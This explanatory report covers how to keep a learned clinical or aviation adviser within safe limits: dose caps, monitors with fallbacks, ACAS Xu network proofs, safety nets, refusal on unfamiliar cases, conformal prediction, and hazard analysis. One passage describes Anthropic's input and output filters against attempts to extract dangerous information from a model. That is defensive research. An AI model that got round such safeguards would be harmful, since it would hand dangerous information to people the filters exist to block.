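A maker who wants more credit could test the product with its intended users. If those users can be treated as independent and they catch all 29 wrong recommendations in a test, the maker can be 95% confident that such users miss no more than about 10%. A test of that size is affordable, even with a second group working without the software to show whether the advice helps overall. Choosing the 29 errors is harder, because the maker may have found few of the product's real mistakes before it goes on sale.

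A hospital could collect the missing cases during routine use by having experts review a random sample of recommendations every few months, as researchers have done with overridden drug warnings. The sample would need to include accepted recommendations, because reviewing only overrides would miss every error that the staff failed to notice. For sepsis doses, the reviewers would often disagree about the right answer, since the intensive care doctors in the simulation chose widely different doses for the same patient before they saw any advice.

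## Can a learned system's advice be kept within safe limits?

Developers can keep a learned adviser's output within limits, but the limits they can guarantee are usually so wide that advice within them can still be wrong for a particular patient. The four main methods are fixed limits on the output, a separate monitor with a simpler fallback, mathematical proof about the model, and refusal to advise on unfamiliar cases. These methods work best when somebody already knows the right answer for every situation, as with the neural networks for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones. They are hardest to apply to free text from a language model.

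### Soft and hard limits on a dose

Hospital infusion pumps have had fixed dose limits for more than twenty years. The hospital compiles a drug library, which gives the usual dose range for each drug in each type of ward. If a nurse enters a dose outside a soft limit, the pump displays a warning, which the nurse can override by confirming the dose. If the dose is outside a hard limit, the pump rejects it, and nobody at the bedside can override the limit.

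Suppose a hospital sets a hard limit of 2.0 micrograms per kilogram per minute (an invented figure) for a vasopressor. A nurse who means to enter 0.3 but types 3.0 cannot start the infusion. If the hospital applies the same limit to a learned adviser, the software cannot display a recommendation of 3.0, whatever the model has learned. An engineer can confirm this with a few tests around the limit, without examining the model.

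The guarantee depends on the units and the patient's recorded weight being correct. If someone enters a weight in pounds as kilograms, the patient receives about 2.2 times the intended dose, but the dose per kilogram still looks normal.

Limits also fail when people can bypass them. In a 2005 trial with cardiac surgery patients, Jeffrey Rothschild and colleagues found that warnings from infusion pumps made no significant difference to the rate of serious medication errors. Nurses had bypassed the drug library for about a quarter of infusions, and they often overrode the warnings. Developers of an adviser can prevent bypassing by checking every recommendation automatically.

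Soft limits may be more useful on an adviser than on a pump. A message that the dose is unusually high gives the nurse a reason to check advice that otherwise looks normal. But if most patients with severe shock need doses above the soft limit, staff will soon dismiss the warning as they do others.

### A monitor with a trusted fallback

A fixed limit is the simplest kind of run-time monitor. ASTM International's F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes a fuller design. It has a complex function that developers cannot fully verify, a monitor that checks for unsafe behaviour, and a simpler recovery function that takes over when the monitor detects a problem. Developers must assure the monitor, the recovery function and the switch between the two functions by conventional means, so the safety argument rests mainly on parts that engineers know how to verify.

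A dose adviser could use the written rule for septic shock as its fallback. The software would calculate the dose under the rule, compare it with the model's recommendation and display the rule's dose if the two differed by more than a set margin. It could instead display no advice, if hospital staff can manage without it. Displaying no advice is not a safe fallback for collision avoidance, because an aircraft that receives no advisory stays on course.

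In templates for safety arguments written for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the monitor of an autonomous system into environmental, health and behaviour guards. In a system that recommends doses, these guards might check whether the patient belongs to the intended group, whether the sensors and software are working, and whether the recommended dose is acceptable.

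Industry has used similar designs. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a learned model that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous aircraft. Conventionally certified subsystems bound and monitor the model's output, and the model does not operate the controls. In an illustrative hazard analysis, they classify failure to detect the runway as Major and allow it once in 10,000 approaches.

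A monitor needs a way to check the model's output independently. An aircraft's other instruments can help show whether a detected runway is in a plausible place. For a drug dose, the written rule is a weaker check, because the hospital presumably bought the model to improve on that rule. The monitor therefore has to allow doses that depart from the rule by some margin, and within that margin it cannot distinguish useful departures from harmful ones.

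### Why neural networks replaced the ACAS Xu tables

The designers of ACAS Xu originally stored its advice in lookup tables. They modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the probabilities of what happens next. From this model they calculated the expected cost of every advisory at each point on a grid of situations. In flight, the system matches the current situation to the grid and gives the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

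Seven values describe the situation: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The horizontal system chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each covers nearly 90 million situations and takes up 944 megabytes, while the latest versions of one common flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the tables, which reduced the storage to less than 3 megabytes.

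The networks imitate the tables least well where the advice matters most. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. These networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of the situations where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it recommends a turn. An average over all situations would hide this difference, because the table gives "clear of conflict" in most of them.

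### What a proof about a network covers

Testers can run a network on millions of examples and still miss an error on an input they didn't try, but a proof covers every input in a defined region. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a method for producing such proofs and applied it to the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

Each network contains 300 units that calculate max(0, x), so they output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. Fixing which case applies to each unit would reduce the network to linear equations, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. The Reluplex solver temporarily allows values that break the max(0, x) rule, corrects them as it goes, and splits the problem into cases only when corrections keep failing. It searches the region for an input that violates the property. Showing that no such input exists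 proves the property.

Some of the results were:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold (lower is better) | 45 | Proved for 41; ran out of time for 4 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never gives "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Proved for all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
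| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network repeats it or gives "clear of conflict" | 1 | Found a violation |

The violation confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 41 successful proofs of the first property took about 110 hours of computing in total. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their solver used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not completely guaranteed.

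Solvers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes 186 checks on these networks and allows less than two minutes for each, whereas some of the original checks took days. Some solvers also produce a proof that another program can check, which addresses the concern about rounding. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests ways of shortening such proofs. When researchers cannot prove that a property always holds, they can now bound how often it fails, as *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) does for ACAS Xu. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) instead adds a final layer that changes any output that would break a listed constraint.

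Large models are still hard to verify formally. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, while the AI Clinician uses 48 features and an image model may have millions of parameters. Durand and colleagues judged in 2023 that formal verifiers did not scale to real aerospace models, and they used statistical testing instead.

A proof about single outputs also does not show that the aircraft will avoid each other, because advice changes from second to second and the aircraft's movement determines the next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this whole loop. They worked backwards from collisions, defined as passing within 500 feet with no vertical separation, to see whether the networks' advice could lead there from a safe distance. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight, and an aircraft that followed every advisory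 immediately, but still found starting positions from which the prototype networks led to collisions. With tighter assumptions about the aircraft's speed, they proved that a version with rounded inputs was safe.

The chosen property can also be wrong. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from 2017 against the original tables and found that four failed for at least one previous advisory. For example, the tables do not always advise a strong right turn for a nearby intruder on the left. Katz and colleagues had proved that property for only one network, so the two results do not conflict. But where a table violates a property, developers have to decide which of the two describes the right behaviour.

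A hospital could ask for similar proofs about a small model that recommends doses, for instance that it never recommends starting a vasopressor when blood pressure is already high. Such a proof would rule out that one bad recommendation whatever the other inputs were, but people would first have to think of it and agree on what counts as high.

### Keeping the table as a check

If a network imitates a table, developers can keep the parts of the table that the network gets wrong. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposed this hybrid design. The team divided the input space into boxes and used a solver to check whether the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box. If the solver could not confirm agreement, they stored that box's table entries in a "safety net". In flight, the system looks in the safety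 net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

The original study was limited to aircraft at the same altitude flying at constant speeds, which still produced 304,000 boxes. The design has since become easier to reproduce. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, released open-source versions for simplified horizontal and vertical systems. Instead of using a solver, they ran the networks on every point of the grid and stored every disagreement:

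| System | Grid points the networks get right | Networks | Safety net | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB | 4.8 MiB |
| Vertical | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

The combined system gives the same advice as the table at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is. A less accurate network only requires a larger safety net. Christensen and colleagues argue that the system meets EASA's objective of a quantified limit on errors with new data, because its error across the grid is zero.

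The newer version's guarantee covers only the grid points, whereas Damour's boxes also covered the space between them. Real aircraft fly between grid points, and the system rounds their situation to the nearest point. The simplified horizontal system also assumes that both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues expect a full version to be considerably larger.

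Boniol and colleagues question whether this task needs a network. They compressed each table into a binary decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions that merges identical branches. Each diagram takes up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes and reproduces its table's advice exactly. The diagrams do not store the score of each advisory, so they cannot yet handle encounters with several aircraft. For a single intruder, however, this exact, conventional method now does the job the networks were introduced to do.

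All of these designs depend on a complete table of approved answers, and nobody has one for sepsis. The designers of ACAS Xu could calculate the best turn from a model of how aircraft move, but doctors often disagree about the right dose.

### Declining to advise on unfamiliar cases

Without such a table, developers can restrict the adviser to situations like those in its training data. A simple version checks whether each input value is within the range seen in training. This would stop a model trained on adults from advising on a newborn. But if the model had been trained on children of all ages, the check would miss a two-year-old recorded as weighing 40 kilograms, because that age and that weight both occur in the data, though never in the same child.

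More advanced detectors score how unfamiliar each case is and withhold advice when the score exceeds a threshold. ADIMA, the aircraft lamp system, used this method to reject motors and empty sockets, but it accepted an unfamiliar green lamp that resembled a blue one. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), an ETH Zürich thesis, points out that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs often overlap considerably in simple detectors. When they do, no threshold separates them cleanly.

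Suppose 100 of a hospital's 10,000 patients are unlike those in the training data, and the system withholds advice whenever a detector flags a patient as unfamiliar. If the detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar patients and 5% of the others, the system will withhold advice for 585 patients, of whom only 90 are unfamiliar. The other ten unfamiliar patients will still receive advice. A stricter threshold would catch some of those ten but flag more ordinary patients, who would lose whatever benefit the advice offers.

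"Unfamiliar" is also hard to define. Valentin considers a model that has seen features A and B in every combination except B with B. A medical equivalent would be a model trained on elderly patients and on dialysis patients, but never on an elderly dialysis patient. The developers would have no data to show whether the model advises well on such a patient. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, found that ISO/PAS 21448, a car safety standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, gave no strict criteria for handling unfamiliar inputs.

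Refusal leaves the hardest cases to the clinician, who may also have seen few similar patients. It is still better than confident wrong advice, as long as the screen clearly shows that the system has given no advice and staff have kept the skills to work without it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets the software return a set of options instead of giving a single recommendation or refusing to give one. The set contains the right option with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. The method works with any model and needs calibration cases with known answers that the developers did not use in training.

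For a diagnosis, the developers could proceed as follows:

1. For each of n calibration cases, calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Choose an error target α, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

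With 999 calibration cases and an error target of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score (1,000 × 0.95). If that score is 0.80, the software lists every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 20%. For a patient with probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure and 15% for chronic lung disease, it would list pneumonia and heart failure.

The method works because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores. The chance that the correct diagnosis scores among the lowest 950 is therefore at least 95%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model produces longer lists, and a list of every possible diagnosis would meet the target but be useless.

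The 95% is an average over similar cases and may not hold for a particular patient. Suppose 90% of patients have common forms of a disease, and their lists contain the right diagnosis 97% of the time. For the other 10%, who have rare forms, the figure could be only 77%, and the average would still be 95%. If the software is then used at a specialist hospital where 40% of patients have rare forms, the average falls to 89%. New equipment or changes in treatment could break the guarantee in less predictable ways.

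Developers can set separate thresholds for known groups, such as patients over 80. To meet a 95% target, they need at least 19 calibration cases in each group, and many more for a stable result. Separate thresholds do not protect groups that the developers did not identify.

Doses raise a further problem because calibration requires the right dose for each case, and hospital records show only the dose a doctor gave, which may not have been the best one. A range calibrated on those records would, with the stated frequency, contain the dose that doctors give, even in situations where they usually give too much.

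### How a dose can pass every check and still be wrong

Consider a patient receiving 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute of the vasopressor, whose blood pressure is adequate. Someone has placed the pressure sensor too high, so it gives a falsely low reading. The adviser recommends 0.40, eight times the current dose. Every method could allow this:

| Method | Why it could allow the dose |
|---|---|
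| Fixed limits | 0.40 is below both the soft limit of 0.5 and the hard limit of 2.0 |
| Monitor with a written rule | The rule uses the same false reading and also calls for more of the drug |
| Proof | The proved property concerns high pressure, and the recorded pressure is low |
| Refusal of unfamiliar cases | Patients with low pressure are common in the training data |
| Conformal prediction | Doctors often gave this dose to patients with similar readings |

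The software cannot detect the error because all its checks use the same data, but a nurse could catch it by noticing that the patient looks well or by checking the height of the sensor.

Tighter limits would help somewhat. Developers could prevent the software from recommending more than double the current dose at once, which would give staff time to see how the patient responds. But some patients in severe shock need a rapid increase, and the limit would delay their treatment. Developers can also penalize sudden changes during training, as researchers did with the AI Clinician, but a penalty only makes such changes less likely.

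Limits also affect how much credit the human deserves for catching errors. Fixed limits mainly remove extreme errors, which people catch most easily. The unsafe doses in the intensive care simulation were extreme errors. If a hospital adds a hard limit that blocks most such doses, the remaining errors will be more moderate, and doctors will probably catch a smaller share of them. An assessor who counts both safeguards should therefore measure the doctors' performance on errors that the limits don't block.

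### Limits on advice from a language model

Free text from a language model has no natural range, unlike a dose, which lies on a scale, or the output of the horizontal version of ACAS Xu, which is one of five advisories. A model that chooses each word or fragment from tens of thousands of possibilities can produce more different paragraphs than anyone could check, and those paragraphs can't be ordered so that everything below some maximum is safe. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" can have opposite effects on a patient.

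Developers can restore limits on a model's written advice by constraining its format. The software can require the model to fill in fields for the drug, dose, unit and route, and can block any word that would break the format as the model writes. The hospital can then restrict the drug field to its own list and apply ordinary dose limits. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng et al., 2025) tested such tools on about 10,000 formats from real software. The best tool supported about twice as many formats as the worst, and the constraints improved accuracy on other tasks by up to 4%. An answer in a valid format can still name the wrong drug. If the developers keep a free-text comment beside the fields, the model can also write "double the dose if there is no response" there without breaking any limit.

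Another approach is to have the model answer from approved sources, such as clinical guidelines, but it can still make claims that those sources don't support. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) checked whether the references in language models' medical answers supported the statements. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support in the cited sources. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so this figure may be out of date. Doctors may also accept a wrong answer when its citations look convincing, as some did with CORA.

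The strictest way to limit a language model's advice is to display only passages copied word for word from approved documents. This limits the output to a finite set of passages that experts have reviewed. The system can still select a passage meant for a different patient, and it loses much of the flexibility that makes language models attractive.

An output filter is a second program that blocks unacceptable answers. In 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that filters on a model's inputs and outputs reduced the success rate of attempts to obtain dangerous information from 86% to 4.4%. The filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. These filters screened for forbidden subjects, chiefly chemical weapons. A wrong dose is harder to detect, because the subject is permitted and the filter would need the right dose for the patient to compare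 it with.

Researchers can prove some properties of small filters that screen text before it reaches a larger language model. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included one such filter, using a dataset about harmful advice from medical chatbots. Solvers had to prove that the filter classified every point in a region of its numerical input space the same way. Such a proof covers only the filter's behavior in that region, not the larger model's answers.

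A filter could also extract each drug and dose from an answer and compare them with the hospital's limits. This would catch a plainly stated tenfold overdose. But if the answer tells a patient to "take two more if the pain continues", the filter would first have to work out which tablets the patient has, how strong they are and how many the patient has already taken.

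## Can the hazards of a learned adviser be listed in advance?

Engineers can list most of the harms a learned adviser could cause, because a dose or a diagnosis can be wrong in only a few ways. But they can't list every situation in which the model will give bad advice, because those situations depend on combinations of inputs that nobody has examined. When researchers tested the AI Clinician against four hazards named by experts, even a version retrained to avoid them made thousands of unsafe recommendations. Statistical methods can estimate how often unlisted failures will occur, but can't identify them.

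### Known and foreseeable hazards

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify the hazards they know about or can foresee. An earlier edition, ISO (2000), already had a step called "Identification of known or foreseeable hazards". ISO confirmed the current 2019 edition in March 2025.

The search for hazards starts from the intended use, but ISO (2020), a guide to applying the standard, also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. For a dose adviser, this would include a nurse treating a child with software meant for adult patients. Given the evidence on automation bias, a manufacturer should probably also treat it as foreseeable that staff will accept a wrong dose without checking it.

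In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a companion document on applying the risk management process to medical devices that use machine learning (ISO, 2026). The 2025 draft had annexes with examples of bias and hazards, which should give manufacturers a better starting list (ISO, 2025). But the final document adds no new process or requirements, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). Manufacturers are therefore still required to identify only the hazards they can foresee. The document also excludes large language models and other generative AI, so makers of advisers based on them have only the general standard.

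### Failure modes and guide words

Manufacturers can choose how to search for hazards, and the best-known methods are much older than machine learning. BSI's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* links their development largely to the growth of the aerospace industry and to concerns about nuclear power.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a system could fail, what would cause the failure and what would happen next. For a dose adviser, they might find problems with obvious remedies, such as a pressure sensor that can read too low, a network that can deliver an old laboratory result, or a small screen that can cut off the last digit of a dose.

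The entry for the model is less useful. The engineers can write "recommends too high a dose" as the failure mode and describe the effect on the patient, but the only cause they can list is that the model has learned something wrong. That doesn't help anyone predict when the failure will occur or prevent it.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes something the system should deliver and combines it with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". Each combination describes a deviation, and the team discusses its causes and consequences. Two guide words applied to a recommended vasopressor dose could give these results:

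| | More | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | The dose is higher than the patient needs | The dose appears after the patient's condition has changed |
| Possible cause | Someone placed the pressure sensor too high, so it reads low | The laboratory took an hour to send a result |
| Consequence | Very high blood pressure, with a risk of bleeding or stroke | The dose suits the patient's earlier condition |
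| Possible safeguard | A second pressure measurement before any large increase | A display of how old the readings are, and no advice if they are too old |

Developers who tested the model only on stored records would probably miss the "late" hazard, because the model gives the right answer for the data it received. The guide word "more" helps the team find faults outside the model, such as the misplaced sensor, but it has the same weakness as FMEA when the cause is something the model has learned.

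### Unsafe actions by the software and the nurse

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which comes from Nancy Leveson's work, treats the nurse as part of the system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains her reasoning that most accidents in complex systems that rely on software begin with unsafe interactions between parts that are working as designed. FMEA, by contrast, looks for parts that have broken.

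Analysts first decide which losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out why someone might take them. In the third of these steps, they check each action against four standard types of error. For the action "the nurse sets the pump to the recommended dose", the list might look like this:

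| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taking the action when it is needed | The nurse dismisses a correct recommendation, and the patient's pressure stays dangerously low |
| Taking the action when it causes harm | The nurse enters a dose that the software based on a false reading |
| Taking it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse raises the vasopressor before giving fluid that the patient needs first |
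| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | The nurse leaves a high dose running after the patient recovers, because the screen shows no new recommendation |

The table includes both accepting and rejecting advice, so an assessor who uses STPA can't treat the override purely as a safeguard. In the last example, every recommendation the software displayed may have been right, and a limit on the dose would not have helped.

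Hagiwara and colleagues applied STPA to software that helps clinicians diagnose disease from images. They examined five actions, from the software giving a diagnosis to the clinician making the final decision, and derived 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to a loss. In one scenario, the explanation is technically correct but doesn't match how the clinician thinks about the case, so the clinician misreads it.

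This list is useful but narrow, because it leaves out poor data and failures of the algorithm, the most direct reasons for a wrong diagnosis. Hagiwara and colleagues accept that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, but claim that their scenarios cover all relevant failures in the interaction between clinician and AI. They did not check that claim against real incidents or with clinicians using the software.

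Unreliable explanations were evidently easier to identify as a hazard than to control. They also proposed a warning for such explanations, based on whether two methods of highlighting an image pick out the same areas. On 40 skin images, agreement averaged 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat anything up to 0.4 as low, so the warning would appear for nearly every patient. Their example of a case that needs extra review scored 0.363, well above the average. They did not report whether diagnoses with low agreement were wrong more often.

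### A few harms with countless causes

All these methods are better at listing harms than at listing the inputs that lead to them. The AI Clinician can give only 25 recommendations, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. Every wrong recommendation is one of those 25 given to the wrong patient or at the wrong time, so a team can discuss all 25 in an afternoon.

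The possible inputs are too many to list. The software reads 48 features of each patient, and even if each feature could only be normal or abnormal, there would be 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 281 trillion. When software has written rules, engineers can read them to see which patients it treats alike, even if it has just as many inputs, but they can't do that with a learned model.

Even a fault that engineers understand well can occur in many different conditions. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 cases from carmakers' hazard analyses, all about a car producing drive force the driver did not request. The cases differ in manoeuvre, road layout, weather, speeds and who is nearby, and the severity of the risk varies with these conditions.

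A list of harms is enough to design some safeguards. For example, a hard limit on the recommended dose blocks a tenfold overdose whatever caused it. But the list also includes doses that are within the limit but too high for a particular patient, and naming that harm doesn't give developers a way to detect it. When a manufacturer claims that its hazard analysis is complete, an assessor should therefore ask whether the analysis lists only the harms or also the conditions that produce them.

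### Four hazards tested on the AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tested the AI Clinician against a list of hazards. Following AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning, they used expert opinion and published research to define four scenarios in which a patient receives too much or too little of the two treatments it recommends. They then searched 984,269 points in intensive care records at which someone had to choose a dose.

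| Unsafe choice | Data points where it was possible | Times clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with blood pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| The maximum vasopressor dose, with blood pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, with low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| The maximum fluid dose, with adequate blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

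Clinicians made at least one of these choices at 21,489 data points, or 2.2% of the total. The rows add up to more than that, presumably because some decisions fit two scenarios. The original AI Clinician made 20,079 unsafe recommendations. It did better than the clinicians in three scenarios, but the difference was not statistically significant for patients with low central venous pressure.

The researchers then retrained the model. The original had learned from a reward for patients who survived 90 days and a penalty for those who died. The new version also received a 30-point penalty, set by trial and error, for every decision that matched one of the four scenarios. It made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, 12% fewer than the clinicians and 1,150 fewer than the original model.

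This improvement is modest, because the retrained model still made an unsafe recommendation at about one data point in 52, even though its developers had specified exactly what it should avoid and tested it on its training data. Thresholds define each scenario, so hard limits on the model's output could have blocked all of these recommendations, as long as the limits covered minimum as well as maximum doses.

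The comparison with clinicians is also uncertain, because some of their "unsafe" choices may have been right. Staff may have deliberately left low blood pressure untreated in dying patients. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude these patients, but some probably remained in the data. Patients with certain kinds of bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure. Clinicians also left low pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If they were right to do so, the model's "safer" advice would have been worse in those cases.

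The study's main limitation is that it counted only the hazards on its list. Festor and colleagues name several they left out, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure. Sudden changes in vasopressor dose, which Habli and colleagues had warned about, were not on the list either. Retraining could have made an unlisted hazard worse. The new model recommended low doses of vasopressor more often than the old one, which probably corrected some untreated low pressure. It may also have recommended the drug to patients who did not need it, but none of the four scenarios covered that. Festor and colleagues call the approach "necessary but not sufficient".

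### A standard that expects unknown hazards

The car industry has a standard based on the assumption that the list will be incomplete. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise because a function was poorly specified or does not perform well enough, even though nothing has broken. It would apply if a car's camera worked but the software did not recognise a pedestrian carrying a large umbrella, whereas a camera failure would fall under ISO 26262.

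*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a perception component can misidentify objects and create a hazard even when its faults require no automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) under ISO 26262.

Under ISO 21448, developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, as *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains. They can test the known hazardous scenarios directly, but they have to show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable without being able to name them. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers decide beforehand how much residual risk they will accept, test whether the risk from known and unknown scenarios stays within that limit, and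 monitor cars on the road to check whether their estimate was accurate.

Developers of a dose adviser could follow the same procedure. They could run the software in several hospitals without showing staff its advice, look for recommendations that experts consider dangerous, and add each new kind to the list. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to collect information after release and check it for hazards they had not recognised. Unlike ISO 21448, it does not require them to estimate the risk from such hazards before release.

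### How often will an unlisted failure occur?

Two simple calculations can provide such an estimate. One applies when testers have seen no failures, and the other when they have seen several kinds of failure.

Suppose the software fails in a fraction p of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

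(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur in at most 1 case in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 cases without a failure. If they see one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 47,000 cases. The earlier figures of 299 drivers and 29 wrong recommendations come from the same reasoning.

If testers have already seen failures, they can use the Good-Turing method to estimate the chance that the next case will show a new type of failure. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes, as *STADS* (2018) recounts. The testers sort the failures into types, count the types that have occurred exactly once, and divide that count by the number of cases. With 12 such types in 2,000 cases, the estimate is 12/2,000, or 0.6%. A hospital that received 200 recommendations a day would at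 first see a new type of failure about once a day.

This works because exactly 12 of the 2,000 cases each show a type of failure that is absent from the other 1,999. A case drawn at random therefore has a 0.6% chance of being new relative to the rest.

If the 2,000 cases included 100 failures, about 12% of future failures would be of a type nobody had listed. A nurse trained on the list would have no warning about those.

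*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends using its estimate of this probability to decide when to release software. It calls the estimate a conservative upper bound, but this is true only on average. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 user encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true figure in 47% of the samples. A manufacturer that wanted a reliable bound would have to add a margin.

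Both calculations assume independent cases, but a dose adviser's cases usually aren't independent. The AI Clinician makes a recommendation every four hours, or 30 for a patient who stays five days. If failures depend mainly on the patient, 30,000 recommendations amount to about 1,000 independent cases. With no failures, they would show only that the software fails for no more than about 3 patients in 1,000.

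The test cases must also represent future use. Neither figure would apply if the hospital started admitting different patients or the developers retrained the model. Fixing each failure as it appears causes the same problem, because the earlier results then apply to an older version of the software.

Another assumption is that testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the upper bound on the failure rate when no failures are observed doubles to 6/n. A test of sepsis doses might show no failures only because experts couldn't agree on which recommendations were wrong.

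The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how testers define a type. If they record all 12 rare failures as "overdose", no type has occurred only once and the estimate falls to zero. If they record separate types for overdoses in patients with heart failure, in patients with kidney failure and so on, the estimate rises. Testers should therefore define the types before they see the results, in enough detail to separate failures that need different safeguards.

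Neither estimate accounts for severity. A new type of failure could be a slightly low dose or a fatal one. For a dangerous drug, developers may need to estimate serious failures separately, which takes many more cases because those failures are rarer.

### Can language models find missing hazards?

Engineers increasingly use language models to suggest hazards. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that using a model to help with STPA produced hundreds of potential losses and thousands of hazards. A long list can include hazards that a tired team would have missed, but someone still has to decide which ones matter.

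Early tests of language models for hazard analysis gave mixed results. Siddique cites a 2023 study in which 64% of a model's responses contained useful information, and a 2024 study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT proposed. In a 2025 test of four models on HAZOP, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense.

More recent models still have trouble with the steps that follow. Wu and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.5, the conditions for each of their car cases and asked them to describe the hazard and give the three ratings that set the safety level under ISO 26262. The models nearly always identified who was at risk. But the best model scored only 0.20 out of 1 for matching the chain of events that the engineers had described, although some mismatches may have been valid alternatives. For the overall risk level, the best score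 was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally.

The models did worst at judging whether people could avoid the harm, the rating that accounts for human intervention. Asking them to write out their reasoning made the results more dangerous, raising the share of cases they wrongly rated as needing no safety level from 14.9% to 41.0%. Engineers who use such a model to suggest hazards should rate the risks themselves, since an underrated hazard may receive no further attention.

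It is harder to test whether a model can find hazards that nobody has thought of. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes HaGen, a tool that learns from reports that pilots, controllers and others send to NASA. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as an emergency landing, and HaGen suggests a combination of causes and a short account of how they led to it. In the version the researchers selected, which used a small language model from 2024, 13% of the outputs were invalid, for example because they described the wrong outcome. A second version took the causes from a separate search algorithm and produced no invalid outputs.

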